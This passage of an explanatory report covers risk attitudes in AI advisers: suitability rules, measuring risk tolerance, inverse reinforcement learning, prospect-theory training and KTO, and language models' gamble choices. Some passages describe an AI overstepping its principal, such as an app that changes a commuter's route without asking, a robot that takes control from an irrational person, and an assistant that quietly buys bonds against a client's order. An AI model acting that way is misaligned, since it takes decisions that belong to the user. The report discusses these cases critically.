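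This is a serious objection to copying what a client does, but not to deferring to her attitude to risk. An assistant can explain the choice in terms of the whole 20 years and defer to her attitude over that period. She may still prefer cash, perhaps because she knows she would panic and sell after two bad years. In that case the 20-year calculation doesn't apply to her, because she wouldn't stay invested that long.

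### What EU and US rules require

Human advisers already have to take a client's attitude to risk into account. Under MiFID II, the main EU law on investment services, a firm that gives advice must check that an investment is suitable for the client. According to Mondaq's *ESMA publishes final guidelines on appropriateness and execution only requirements*, this means the investment must meet the client's objectives, including her risk tolerance. She must also be able to bear the risks financially and have enough knowledge and experience to understand them.

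An investment has to pass every part of the EU suitability test. If a client would happily put his savings into one company's shares but needs the money for next year's rent, the shares are unsuitable for him. His attitude to risk therefore counts only within the limits of what he can afford to lose.

The EU's securities regulator, ESMA, explains in its *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2022) how firms should apply the suitability test, including when they give advice through automated systems. Firms should ask about matters such as the client's family, age, job security and future expenses, because these affect how much she can afford to lose. Firms that use robo-advisers should also tell her how far humans are involved and whether her answers are the only information about her that they use.

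The guidelines also cover questionnaire design. Firms should avoid technical language, layouts that steer people towards an answer, and questions that cover several things at once. They should generally not let clients skip questions. To check that a client understands how risk relates to return, they should consider showing her examples of possible gains and losses and seeing how she responds.

ESMA holds the firm responsible for assessing which investments suit a client. The firm should not suggest that the client makes this decision, and it cannot escape its duty with a disclaimer. So a robo-adviser in the EU cannot act purely as the client's proxy. It has to find out her attitude to risk and take it seriously, but it also has to assess for itself which investments are suitable.

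On 12 November 2026, the European Parliament voted by 300 to 286 to reject a directive that would have amended the suitability requirements, according to *EU Retail Investment Strategy* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox. The directive's future is uncertain, and the existing requirements remain in force for now.

In the United States, brokers who advise ordinary investors must follow Regulation Best Interest, which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2019. Their recommendations must be in the customer's best interest, given circumstances such as her risk tolerance, financial situation, time horizon and need for ready cash. Robo-advisers generally register as investment advisers instead, and a 1940 law gives them a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act in the client's interest. Neither set of rules has a separate test of capacity for loss like the one in EU law, although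 a customer's financial situation includes much of the same information.

US rules for 401(k) workplace retirement plans rely more on informing savers. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that plan operators must show each fund's returns over one, five and ten years next to those of a market index, in a form that makes the funds easy to compare. They recommend similar disclosure for AI assistants. For example, a company that offered cautious and bold travel assistants could publish how often each one's users missed flights and how long they waited at airports.

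Capacity for loss concerns how much harm a loss would do to a client, while risk tolerance concerns the chances the client is willing to take, which also reflects any pure risk aversion. Choices between lotteries do not separate the two, so a service that assessed clients only by such choices could mistake a bold client for one who can afford to lose.

### Measuring an attitude to risk

One of the best-known methods of measuring risk attitudes is a list of ten choices that the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury published in 2002. In each choice, the safer option pays $2.00 or $1.60 and the riskier one pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize is the same for both options and rises from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. The safer option has the higher average payoff in the first four choices and the riskier option does in the rest, so a risk-neutral person switches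 to the riskier option at the fifth choice, while a cautious person switches later.

Clatterbuck and colleagues report that, across conditions, 56% to 81% of participants were risk-averse, 13% to 29% were risk-neutral, and 6% to 15% were risk-seeking. Rabin's theorem implies that the diminishing marginal utility of money can't explain much risk aversion over sums this small. The list also can't show how large a loss someone could afford.

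People were also more cautious overall when real money was at stake, and became more so as the payments grew. When the payments were hypothetical, larger sums made little difference. Holt and Laury concluded that people usually underestimate how much they will avoid risk. This is a problem for investment questionnaires, which have to ask about imaginary losses. A client who says she would keep her investments through a 30% fall may well sell when it happens.

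Another method is to ask people how willing they are to take risks. Thomas Dohmen and colleagues asked about 22,000 people in Germany to rate their willingness from 0 (completely unwilling) to 10 (completely willing). According to Clatterbuck and colleagues, the answers were a fairly reliable guide to people's general attitude and predicted their choices in experiments with real payments. Facts such as whether someone smoked or had committed traffic offences were also informative.

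Dohmen and colleagues also asked about risk in particular areas of life, including driving, health and money. The answers had correlations of about 0.5 with each other. This is strong for a survey, but answers about one area still account for only about a quarter of the variation in answers about another. A single underlying factor accounted for about 60% of the variation, but this adds little evidence of a general attitude to risk beyond the correlations themselves, since five measures that all had correlations of 0.5 with each other would give exactly 60%. A robo-adviser should therefore ask clients about financial risk rather than infer their attitude to it from how they drive.

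In a 2014 review, Holt and Laury found little evidence that people who are cautious in one lottery task are cautious in another. People are much more risk-averse when they sell lotteries than when they buy them, and different methods rank the same people differently by how cautious they are. The review also found little evidence that choices in these tasks explain how willing people say they are to take risks in everyday life, which is hard to reconcile with the results from Germany.

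Some of the disagreement may be noise. If two tasks were each as reliable as the answers of Tversky and Kahneman's students, their results would have a correlation of only 0.55 even if they measured exactly the same attitude. A service could reduce this noise by asking several similar questions and averaging the answers. But if a client really has different attitudes when buying and selling, more questions will not reveal a single underlying attitude.

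A service could also study a client's past trades. This avoids relying on her memory or on hypothetical choices, but the record may not show which alternatives she considered. A client who kept her savings in cash for years may have been cautious, or she may never have considered anything else.

Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend first asking each user the question from Dohmen's survey and using the answer to place the user in one of five broad groups. In their example, an assistant would send someone who answers 0 or 1 to the airport six hours before an international flight, someone who answers 4, 5 or 6 three hours before, and someone who answers 9 or 10 one hour before. The assistant could then learn from the user's reactions, but would not apply what it learned about flights to decisions about the user's health or savings.

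They present this as a proposal that still needs testing. Its main weakness is that the answers only rank people. A client who answers 7 is probably bolder than one who answers 4, but neither number measures how much average return either would give up for a smaller chance of loss. Someone at the company has to decide which portfolio goes with a 7, so even a service that aims to be a proxy relies on its developers' judgement.

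### The trouble with fitting one formula

Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against choosing one theory of risk, estimating its parameters from a client's answers and using the resulting formula to pick her investments. Their reasons are that researchers disagree about which theory describes people best and that different people seem to fit different theories. The same person may also fit different theories at different times. For example, many people buy both insurance and lottery tickets, and a utility curve that explains one does not easily explain the other.

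A short example shows how much the choice of theory can matter. Suppose a client switches to the riskier option at the seventh choice on Holt and Laury's list. Each of these three models predicts exactly that:

| Model | The fund that turns $10,000 into $12,000 or $9,000 |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, with the square root of each payoff as its utility | Worth $10,446, so she invests |
| REU, with r(p) = p² and every dollar equally valuable | Worth $9,750, so she keeps the cash |
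| Prospect theory, with the 1992 median parameters | The $1,000 loss outweighs the $2,000 gain, so she keeps the cash |

The investor's ten answers fit all three models, but the models give different results for the first real investment she considers. If the service's developers had chosen one model in advance, its advice would depend on their choice as much as on her attitude to risk. More questions could distinguish the models, but the service would need consistent answers to all of them, and people often answer inconsistently.

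Clatterbuck and colleagues expect flexible statistical models to do better than any fixed theory, because the models can learn patterns that no theory predicts. Such models can also learn the quirks of a particular questionnaire, which is why the researchers prefer broad groups to precise estimates.

These objections concern descriptions of clients, not standards of rational choice. A developer who thinks people ought to maximise expected utility could still build an investment tool that maximises it, and defend the tool with the usual arguments for the independence axiom. But the developer should tell clients that the tool follows the developer's standard rather than their own attitudes to risk.

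### Limits on deference

Some clients want to take risks that no responsible adviser would help with. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine an investment assistant so willing to take risks that it puts all of a client's savings into lottery tickets or fashionable cryptocurrencies. They observe that a human adviser cannot stop a client from spending all his savings on cryptocurrency, but does not have to help him. The same limit makes sense for an AI assistant. If it openly refuses the order, the client can still go elsewhere, but quietly buying bonds instead would take over a decision that belongs to him.

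A developer who makes reckless users approve every decision transfers responsibility to them only if they have the time and information to refuse. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn against this approach, citing an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car first alerted its human supervisor 0.2 seconds before the impact, yet she was the only party to face criminal charges. Similarly, a client who has only a few seconds to accept a complicated trade has not really chosen its risks.

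An assistant also has to stop deferring to its user where other people bear the risk. Copying a cautious user does not protect those people, because caution about one thing can make a person reckless about another. In an example from Clatterbuck and colleagues, a passenger is so worried about being late that her car drives 30 miles per hour over the speed limit. A client's savings may also belong partly to her partner, which is why ESMA tells firms to take account of her marital status.

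Large numbers of assistants could affect people who never use one. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that if many assistants were much bolder than the average investor, they could drive up prices and force cautious people to take more risk to keep up. They compare this to a motorway where everyone is speeding and a careful driver is safer if she speeds too. No single client causes such an effect, so it is a matter for developers and regulators.

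A further problem arises when one decision-maker has to defer to several people at once. Thoma reports a group of results from social choice theory, the study of how to make decisions for groups, which show that respecting everyone's attitude to risk can conflict with choosing what is certain to turn out better. Suppose a fund has two members and must choose between two plans, whose results depend on a coin toss:

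| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | Ann gets 30, Bill gets 100 | Ann gets 30, Bill gets 0 |
| Plan 2 | Ann gets 100, Bill gets 60 | Ann gets 0, Bill gets 60 |

Plan 1 gives Ann a certain 30 and gives Bill 100 if a fair coin lands heads. Plan 2 gives Ann 100 if the coin lands heads and gives Bill a certain 60. Ann is cautious, with r(p) = p², so she values an even chance of 100 at 25 and prefers plan 1. Bill is bold, with r(p) = √p, so he values the same chance at about 71 and also prefers plan 1. A fund that defers to its members must therefore choose plan 1. But under both plans, one member gets 100 if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, while the other gets a certain sum, which is 30 under plan 1 and 60 under plan 2. Anyone who cares equally about both members should therefore think that plan 2 is certain to turn out better.

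This is a good reason for a government or a shared pension fund to hesitate before deferring to everyone's attitude to risk. It is a much weaker reason for a robo-adviser with separate accounts to hesitate, because Ann and Bill each get the gamble they prefer with their own money, and neither has a claim on what the other might have had.

For a robo-adviser, poor measurement of clients' risk attitudes is usually the more pressing problem. If one questionnaire puts a client in the moderate group and another puts her in the aggressive group, the service does not know her attitude well enough to choose between the moderate and aggressive portfolios for her. It should first check that she could afford the losses in either. It can then show her what each would have gained and lost in the past and ask which she wants, since this is much closer to her actual decision than a lottery for $3.85.

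Clatterbuck and colleagues also suggest asking the client again after a bad result. The assistant could tell her that the loss had a 20% chance, and ask whether she still wants to make decisions like that one. This tests whether she accepts the risk after losing money. But the assistant should ask the same question after a good result, because a client who hears it only after losses will probably become more cautious each time.

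## Machines that learn goals from human choices

An investment service can ask its client what she wants, but a navigation app or a household robot must often infer what a person wants from her behaviour alone. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for doing this. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and the machine learns by trial and error to earn the highest total score on average. In the inverse version, the machine observes a person's behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it.

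Learning a person's goals can be more useful than copying her behaviour. A machine that only copies a driver repeats her mistakes and has nothing to copy on roads she never took. But to infer a person's goals from her behaviour, the machine also needs a model of how her goals lead to her actions. Most methods assume that she picks the best action for her goals, or does so apart from random errors. A common formula makes the probability of an action proportional to e^(α × EU), where EU is the action's expected utility. If α is zero, she chooses at random, and as α grows she comes closer to always choosing the best action.

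### One refused bet, two goals

Suppose a commuter's usual route always takes the same time. Her navigation app offers another route that is equally likely to be 15 minutes faster or 10 minutes slower, which saves 2.5 minutes on average. She takes her usual route. Let *a* be how much she values each minute saved and *b* how much she dislikes each minute lost.

- If she maximises expected utility, 0.5 × 15a < 0.5 × 10b, so a < 0.67b.
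- If she also multiplies losses by 2.25, as the median student did in Tversky and Kahneman's study, 0.5 × 15a < 0.5 × 2.25 × 10b, so a < 1.5b.

Under the expected utility model, a minute lost matters to her at least one and a half times as much as a minute saved. Perhaps she has to be at work by nine and gains little by arriving early. Under the loss-averse model, every minute may matter equally to her, and her goal may be to spend less time travelling.

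These goals lead to different advice even when nothing is uncertain. Suppose she could switch to a bus that is always 15 minutes faster on Mondays and 10 minutes slower on Tuesdays. The switch makes her worse off if the expected utility model is right, but saves her five minutes a week if every minute counts the same. She might refuse this bus too, because Tuesday's ten minutes would still feel like a loss. So we could describe her behaviour accurately and still not know whether loss aversion is part of what she wants or a mistake in how she pursues it. The doctor faced the same question with the woman with back pain.

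Allowing for random slips doesn't help. If every minute counts the same and α is 0.2 per minute, the probability that she refuses the faster route is 38% on any one day, but about 1 in 290 million on 20 days in a row. An app that allows only for slips will therefore infer that she wants something else, and further refusals will make it more confident in that wrong inference.

### Why behaviour does not separate goals from errors

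Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of data on a person's choices is enough by itself to determine her goals. They divide a person into a reward function R, which represents her goals, and a planner p, which turns goals into actions and contains all her biases. Together these produce her policy π, which specifies what she would do in every situation, so p(R) = π. The proof assumes that the machine knows π perfectly.

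Any goal R is compatible with any policy π, because one possible planner ignores R and always produces π. The machine therefore cannot rule out any goal, and whatever it does, it will fall short of the best result for some goal by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

Scientists face a similar difficulty, since countless theories fit any set of data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this preference, known as Occam's razor, fails here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and consider three absurd explanations of a person's behaviour:

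- She wants nothing, and her planner produces π regardless.
- At every moment she wants to do exactly what she does, and her planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- At every moment she wants to avoid doing what she does, and her planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The proof that these are among the simplest explanations has three steps.

1. Take any planner and reward function that explain her behaviour, including the true ones. The short instruction "run the planner on the reward function" turns them into π, so a program for π is barely longer than a program for the explanation.
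2. Another short instruction turns π into any of the absurd explanations.
3. Each absurd explanation is therefore at most slightly more complex than the true one.

A similar trick reverses her goals. One can replace R with −R, and p with a planner that changes the sign of its reward function and then works as p does. The two changes cancel out, so the behaviour is the same and the program is only a little longer. By this measure, a commuter who wants short journeys and is averse to delays is about as simple as one who wants long journeys but chooses as if she wanted the opposite.

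Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the true explanation is much more complex than the absurd ones, so a preference for simplicity would favour the absurd ones. They reason that a sensible account of a person has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, and that people's judgements about what is rational vary with their culture and even with the order of the questions. One of their examples is Slovic and Tversky's experiment, in which participants disagreed about the Allais lotteries. Even without this claim, simplicity gives the machine no reason to choose between a person's goals and their exact opposite if the two are about equally simple.

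### Replies to the proof

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct explanation is the single symbol 0, but she would already have to know that explanation. The result holds in any language that can express "run the planner" and "change the sign" briefly.

Other replies change the measure of simplicity. One could count a program's running time as well as its length, but the explanation that the person wants nothing runs about as fast as the policy. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function does not help, because each absurd explanation has a trivial planner or a trivial reward function. Requiring both to be equally complex would exclude all three absurd explanations. But one could then use one of them in some situations and another in the rest, dividing the complexity between the planner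 and the reward function to satisfy the rule.

A more promising idea is to look at how the person reaches her decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob, who is betting confidently. She has a strong hand and stays in, which is consistent with two opposite goals. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. An observer who could read the procedure in Alice's head might see whether it used the cards or Bob's confidence, and so identify her goal. But the observer would need to know what the quantities in the procedure stood for, which is hard to establish for a brain.

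People infer one another's goals every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that their proof applies to people too, so people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. For example, an onlooker who sees a commuter refuse a faster route assumes that she does not enjoy delays.

Asking the commuter does not avoid the problem, because her answers are also behaviour. "I hate being late" could come from a person who hates being late or from one whose planner makes her say the opposite of what she wants. We believe her because we assume that people usually know what they want and say so when they have no reason to lie. This assumption is sensible, but her behaviour does not establish it.

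Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions, and compare their result to David Hume's point that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is. Even for premises that seem closer to psychology, such as the premise that people rarely want delays, a psychologist would need another normative assumption to test them, because the test requires some way to tell what people want from what they do by mistake.

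Despite this result, weak assumptions can exclude many explanations of a person's choices. Suppose we assume only that a person gets more of what she wants than she would by acting at random. This rules out the explanations that the commuter wants nothing or that she always does what she least wants. It does not rule out the explanation that she wants to do exactly what she does. To exclude that one, we have to assume that people sometimes make mistakes and specify which choices are mistakes.

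If an app wrongly classifies the commuter's refusals as errors and then maximises what it takes to be her goal, it has a reason to change her route without asking. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a robot that served an irrational person's preferences as well as possible would take control away from her. They add that their framework does not yet include self-determination. A designer who thinks that the choice of route belongs to the commuter has to add that as a separate premise.

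### Models of biased choosers

Some researchers had already begun to supply the missing assumptions by describing particular biases. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) begins with a person who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model could predict her smoking accurately and still be wrong about what she values.

They studied false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, a pattern in which the value of a reward falls steeply over short delays and slowly over long ones. If a reward *d* days away is worth 1/(1 + d) of its immediate value, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. On day 30, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

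In one set of simulations, a person walks through a small town to find lunch. Alice takes the shortest path to a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Beth takes a longer path that avoids the doughnut shop. From the person's route, the program calculates the probability of many possible combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience and randomness. Beth may be avoiding temptation, or she may have been heading for a noodle shop that she didn't know was closed.

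In one test, the person ate doughnuts on two trips and went to the café on one. A model without hyperbolic discounting infers that she prefers doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' program gave a 59% probability that she prefers the café, and 54% of 50 human judges (27 people) agreed, which is too close to an even split to distinguish from one. In another experiment, 120 judges rated temptation as the best explanation of a route like Alice's, but they had first seen two trips that suggested she liked the café.

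The program makes two normative assumptions. It takes the value of a meal before discounting as the person's real preference, so it treats giving in to a doughnut as a lapse rather than as evidence of what the person prefers. It also uses human judges as the standard of success, on the grounds that people are good at reading one another in familiar situations. Evans and colleagues wanted later work to find a better standard. Later researchers have added other biases, such as those in planning by stages, and have tried to learn the planner itself, starting from a nearly rational one and adjusting it to fit behaviour.

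Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that people are risk-neutral, meaning that they minimise their average cost. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) extends a method that Majumdar and colleagues presented earlier that year. The method infers a person's attitude to risk within a family of measures that range from the average cost to the worst possible cost. One well-known measure in the family is conditional value at risk, the average cost across the worst cases, such as the worst 10%.

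A machine that assumes the wrong risk measure can misjudge how much a person wants to avoid an outcome. Suppose that following another car closely carries a 5% chance of a crash, with a loss of 100, and otherwise no loss, while keeping back brings a certain loss of 10. Following closely has an average loss of 5, so a risk-neutral driver does it. Another driver judges each option by its average loss in the worst 10% of cases. Half of those cases are crashes if she follows closely, so she counts the loss as 50 and keeps back. A machine that assumed she was risk-neutral would infer that she assigns a crash a loss of more than 200, when the true figure is 100.

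Singh and colleagues tested the method on ten people in a driving simulator, who had to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. With about a minute of training data from each person, the method reproduced driving styles from very cautious to risk-neutral. It also predicted behaviour better than a risk-neutral model did, especially where a crash was possible. These results are useful evidence that the method can predict behaviour, though they come from few people and a single game, and they do not show that it found the drivers' true goals. The cautious driver in the example, who strongly dislikes risk, behaves exactly like a risk-neutral driver who thinks the chance of a crash is 50% instead of 5%. Only the risk-neutral driver has a false belief that needs correcting. *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (2023),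 a later paper, estimates a person's risk aversion by asking them questions.

The method also cannot represent people who seek risk. Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, include them by using a value function based on prospect theory, which can make the same person cautious about gains and bold about losses. They observe that engineers had mostly modelled people as they ought to be, and they want to model how people actually behave, partly to predict how they respond to incentives. Their main example is a passenger responding to a ride-sharing company's changing prices. The company can predict the passenger's response without deciding which of her habits are errors, but a machine that chose rides for her would have to decide that.

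### Prospect theory as the machine's objective

In inverse reinforcement learning, a descriptive model helps the machine infer a person's goals despite her biases. Some systems instead make the biases part of the goal. *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Prashanth L.A., Jie and colleagues, 2015; conference paper 2016) replaces the average reward in reinforcement learning with its value under the 1992 version of prospect theory. The paper applies this method to traffic lights in a simulated road network. The controller treated each delay as a gain or loss relative to the delay under fixed-timer lights, and it used the median parameters that Tversky and Kahneman estimated from the students in their study.

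The change makes learning harder. The prospect-theory value of a whole journey, unlike an average, is not the sum of values for its parts, so the standard step-by-step methods do not apply. The controller instead tries two small, opposite changes to its settings, simulates many journeys with each, and moves towards the better one. It also needs more simulations, because rare outcomes carry so much weight. By the paper's bound, halving the error in an estimate takes about ten times as many samples with these parameters, compared with four times for an ordinary average.

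In 100 test simulations, this controller achieved a higher prospect-theory value than controllers that minimised the average delay or left out the probability weights. This result is to be expected, because only this controller maximised the measure used to score them all. The test included no reports from drivers about which lights they preferred.

The further premise is that serving people well means ranking uncertain results as they would, biases included. A route planner built on this principle would keep the loss-averse commuter on her usual route. If every minute counts the same to her, she is about 50 minutes worse off over 20 working days. Bleichrodt and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same theory when they removed loss aversion and probability weighting from patients' answers.

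Prashanth L.A. and colleagues also defend the probability weights as protection against errors in a machine's estimates. In their example, a 0.1% chance of $10,000 is worth slightly less on average than a certain $11, but if the true chance is 0.2%, the gamble is worth nearly twice as much as the $11. Giving extra weight to small probabilities would help if estimates of them were usually too low, but it increases the error when they are too high. With the 1992 parameters, the machine would prefer the gamble to the $11 until the chance fell to about 1 in 18,000, when the gamble is worth 55 cents on average.

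Lepel and Barakat developed a more direct way to train such agents in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). In the blog post *Human and AI differences in decision making under risk* (2026), Velez tried the method on a simulated walk along a cliff, where wind sometimes pushes the agent towards the edge and safer paths take longer. When every outcome was a loss, an agent that maximised its average reward mostly chose a middle path. An agent with prospect theory's probability weights but no loss aversion took the safest path 58% of the time, and adding loss aversion raised this to 79%.

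In another of Velez's tests, the ordinary agent always took the safe path, while the prospect-theory agent took the risky path 28% of the time. Velez had set the reference point near the best result the risky path could give, so the safe path's reward counted as a loss. Whether such an agent seeks or avoids risk can therefore depend on the reference point its programmer chooses, and prospect theory does not specify what that point should be.

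### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

After a language model has learned from a large body of text, developers usually train it further on people's judgements of its answers. One popular method, direct preference optimization (DPO), needs pairs of answers marked to show which one people preferred. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) propose Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, the best-known use of prospect theory in training language models, which needs only a label of good or bad for each answer.

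For a prompt x and an answer y, let

r = log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model now gives that answer and π_ref(y | x) is the probability before this training. The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the answers the model now gives. The value of an example is

v(x, y) = λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀)) if the answer is good

v(x, y) = λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r)) if the answer is bad

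where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Training minimises the loss

L = the average of λ − v(x, y) over all examples

where λ is λ_D for good answers and λ_U for bad ones. Suppose β is 0.1, both multipliers are 1, z₀ is 2 and r is 10. A good answer then has a value of σ(0.8), or about 0.69, and adds 0.31 to the loss. A bad answer with the same r adds 0.69, so training pushes its probability down. When r is very far from z₀, the curve is almost flat and the example has little effect. This helps the model to ignore wrongly labelled answers, but it may also ignore correct ones that are hard to learn.

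The formula keeps prospect theory's reference point and the general shape of its value function. It leaves out probability weighting, because people who judge an answer do not see the probabilities of all the answers the model might have given. It replaces the original curve because that curve makes training unstable. By default, λ_D and λ_U are both 1, so the formula has no loss aversion.

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested several versions on school mathematics problems and on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

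| Training method | Mathematics | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| Standard KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO without a reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with a straight line instead of the S-curve | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| KTO with bad answers counting double | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| KTO with good answers counting double | 43.0 | 45.3 |

Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that methods of this kind work partly because they reflect human biases. The table gives that idea mixed support. The S-curve clearly helps, but the reason may be technical, since with a straight line the model can keep reducing the loss by making bad answers ever less likely. The version that counts bad answers double is closest to human loss aversion, and it does worse than the standard version on both tests. The researchers generally recommend giving good answers as a group at least as much weight as bad ones, except in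 tasks such as preventing toxic language, where avoiding harm matters more. They choose these weights by how well the model performs, not by how people feel about losses.

Other researchers have applied the method to image generators (*Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, 2024) and built on it to make reasoning models more factual (*MR-Align*, 2025).

The value function in Kahneman-Tversky Optimization represents how a person values a model's answers, so the method does not train the model to choose among gambles as people do. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that a curve fitted to bets on money is "almost certainly different from how humans perceive the relative goodness of text". In training, the parameter β, which they call a measure of risk aversion, controls how quickly an example stops having an effect. If the people who label the answers approve of advice to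 take the gamble with the highest average payoff, the method will train the model to give that advice, however loss-averse they are with their own money.

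## The risk attitudes of language models

Developers rarely choose a language model's attitude to risk. A model first learns to predict human text, then learns from example answers, from people's judgements and often from problems in mathematics and programming. Any of these stages could affect how it chooses between gambles, so researchers measure its attitude much as they would a person's, by offering it choices. Their results seem to conflict. Some models nearly always pick the option with the higher average payoff, some are cautious, and some answer like people.

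### Three pairs of gambles

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, offered the same gambles to 20 language models, mostly from 2025, and to 360 people in the United States. They used three pairs:

| Pair | Option A | Option B | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | $33.00 and $32.64 |
| 2 | 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain | $4,000 and $3,500 |
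| 3 | 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.70 and $0.80 |

Each pair also had a version with losses instead of gains, in which the other option had the better average payoff. Some questions stated the odds, while others showed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option and left the chooser to work out the odds. Ge and colleagues also switched the order of the options and asked for either no explanation, one sentence or a brief mathematical explanation. Each model answered each of the resulting 324 questions ten times.

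The researchers compared the answers with those of a hypothetical agent that always picks the option with the higher average payoff. For each question, they recorded how often each chooser picked a given option, then calculated the correlation between these rates for pairs of choosers. A correlation of 1 means the rates moved together perfectly, and 0 means they were unrelated.

The seven frontier models fell into two groups. The three reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), which are trained to work through a problem before answering, had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the payoff maximiser. The four conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) had correlations below 0.5. People's correlation with the maximiser was only 0.14. None of the seven models closely matched people, and the closest, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a correlation of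 0.42 with them.

Reasoning models gave nearly the same answers whichever option came first and whether the question was about gains or losses. Conversational models often changed their answers when these changed, and the switch between gains and losses affected them more than it affected people. The conversational models therefore do not depart from the maximiser simply because they copied human biases from human text.

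When shown past payoffs, every frontier model behaved less like the maximiser and more like people. The change was large for conversational models and mostly modest for reasoning models, although smaller open reasoning models also changed a lot. People shown past payoffs behaved more like the maximiser, which probably explains why the reasoning models that changed little looked more human on those questions.

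### Does training in mathematics make the difference?

Ge and colleagues think that training in mathematical reasoning explains the difference between the two groups. They compared the published conversational and reasoning versions of three open models, two Qwen models from Alibaba and one Olmo model from the Allen Institute for AI. In all three comparisons, the reasoning version was closer to the payoff maximiser. When the questions stated the odds, the open reasoning models also agreed with each other, with correlations of at least 0.98.

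The Olmo developers also publish copies of their models from successive stages of training. The copies showed no systematic change from the later stages, in which a model learns from preferences between answers and then from rewards for correct answers. Ge and colleagues therefore suspect that the first stage is responsible, in which the model learns from example answers.

The conversational Olmo model complicates this explanation because it began as a copy of the reasoning model, taken after that model's first training stage, and so had already learned from the reasoning examples. If those examples made the reasoning model behave like a payoff maximiser, later conversational training must have weakened the effect.

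The comparison also does not separate the effect of training from the effect of calculating before answering. A reasoning model usually writes out its working first, so it can multiply 80% by $5,000 and compare the averages before it chooses. The prompts asked for a choice "plus" an explanation, so a conversational model could easily choose first and explain afterwards. Conversational models were often further from the maximiser when asked for mathematics than when asked for one sentence. Ge and colleagues did not test whether explaining before choosing would change the results, which would be a useful next experiment.

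Poor arithmetic could explain much of what the conversational models did, and if so, "risk attitude" is the wrong name for it. The reasoning models' choices are only partly explained by their better arithmetic, because a cautious person can know that the gamble averages $4,000 and still take the $3,500. These models mostly chose the option with the higher average, perhaps because exercises about gambles so often treat it as the correct answer.

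### What three pairs cannot show

Six of the 20 models are the unfinished copies of Olmo, so the sample is less varied than 20 separate models would be. The small number of gambles is a bigger problem. Ge and colleagues suggest that people's choices correlated so weakly with the maximiser's because the chosen pairs bring out the ways people depart from it, so 0.14 is not a general measure of how people choose. In the first pair, the averages differ by only 36 cents. Over 20 past payoffs, the worse option will look better almost half the time, so a score on this pair depends heavily on whether the maximiser calculates the averages from the sample or from the true odds.

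Ge and colleagues also fitted a version of prospect theory to the answers. For GPT-5.1, their main estimate of the value function's exponent is 0.87, which suggests caution about gains, but their 95% confidence interval runs from 1.28 to 1.35, which suggests risk seeking. For people, one version of the formula gives an exponent of 0.87 and another gives 0.04, with equally small errors. Three pairs of gambles are evidently too few to tell these attitudes apart, and Ge and colleagues advise against treating the fitted numbers as precise.

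The human benchmark also combines the choices of many participants. If half of them always played safe and half always gambled, the combined figures would resemble those of someone choosing at random. A model with a low correlation to the combined figures might still choose exactly as some participants do.

### Older models and human-like answers

An earlier study, *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2025), found that models' preferences were becoming more like those of humans. It tested 12 models from 2023 and 2024 on 16 questions that psychologists had used to reveal human biases, asking each model each question 100 times. Six questions concerned preferences, including attitudes to risk, and ten concerned beliefs, such as estimates of probability.

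Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly human-like answers to five of the six preference questions, Claude 3 Opus to four, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B to three each, and the older Claude 2 to only one. Newer models were significantly more human-like than older ones, but the difference between large and small models was not statistically significant. On the belief questions the trend was the opposite, and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten. Bini and colleagues guess that training on human feedback made the models' preferences more human, while more data and computing power improved their beliefs.

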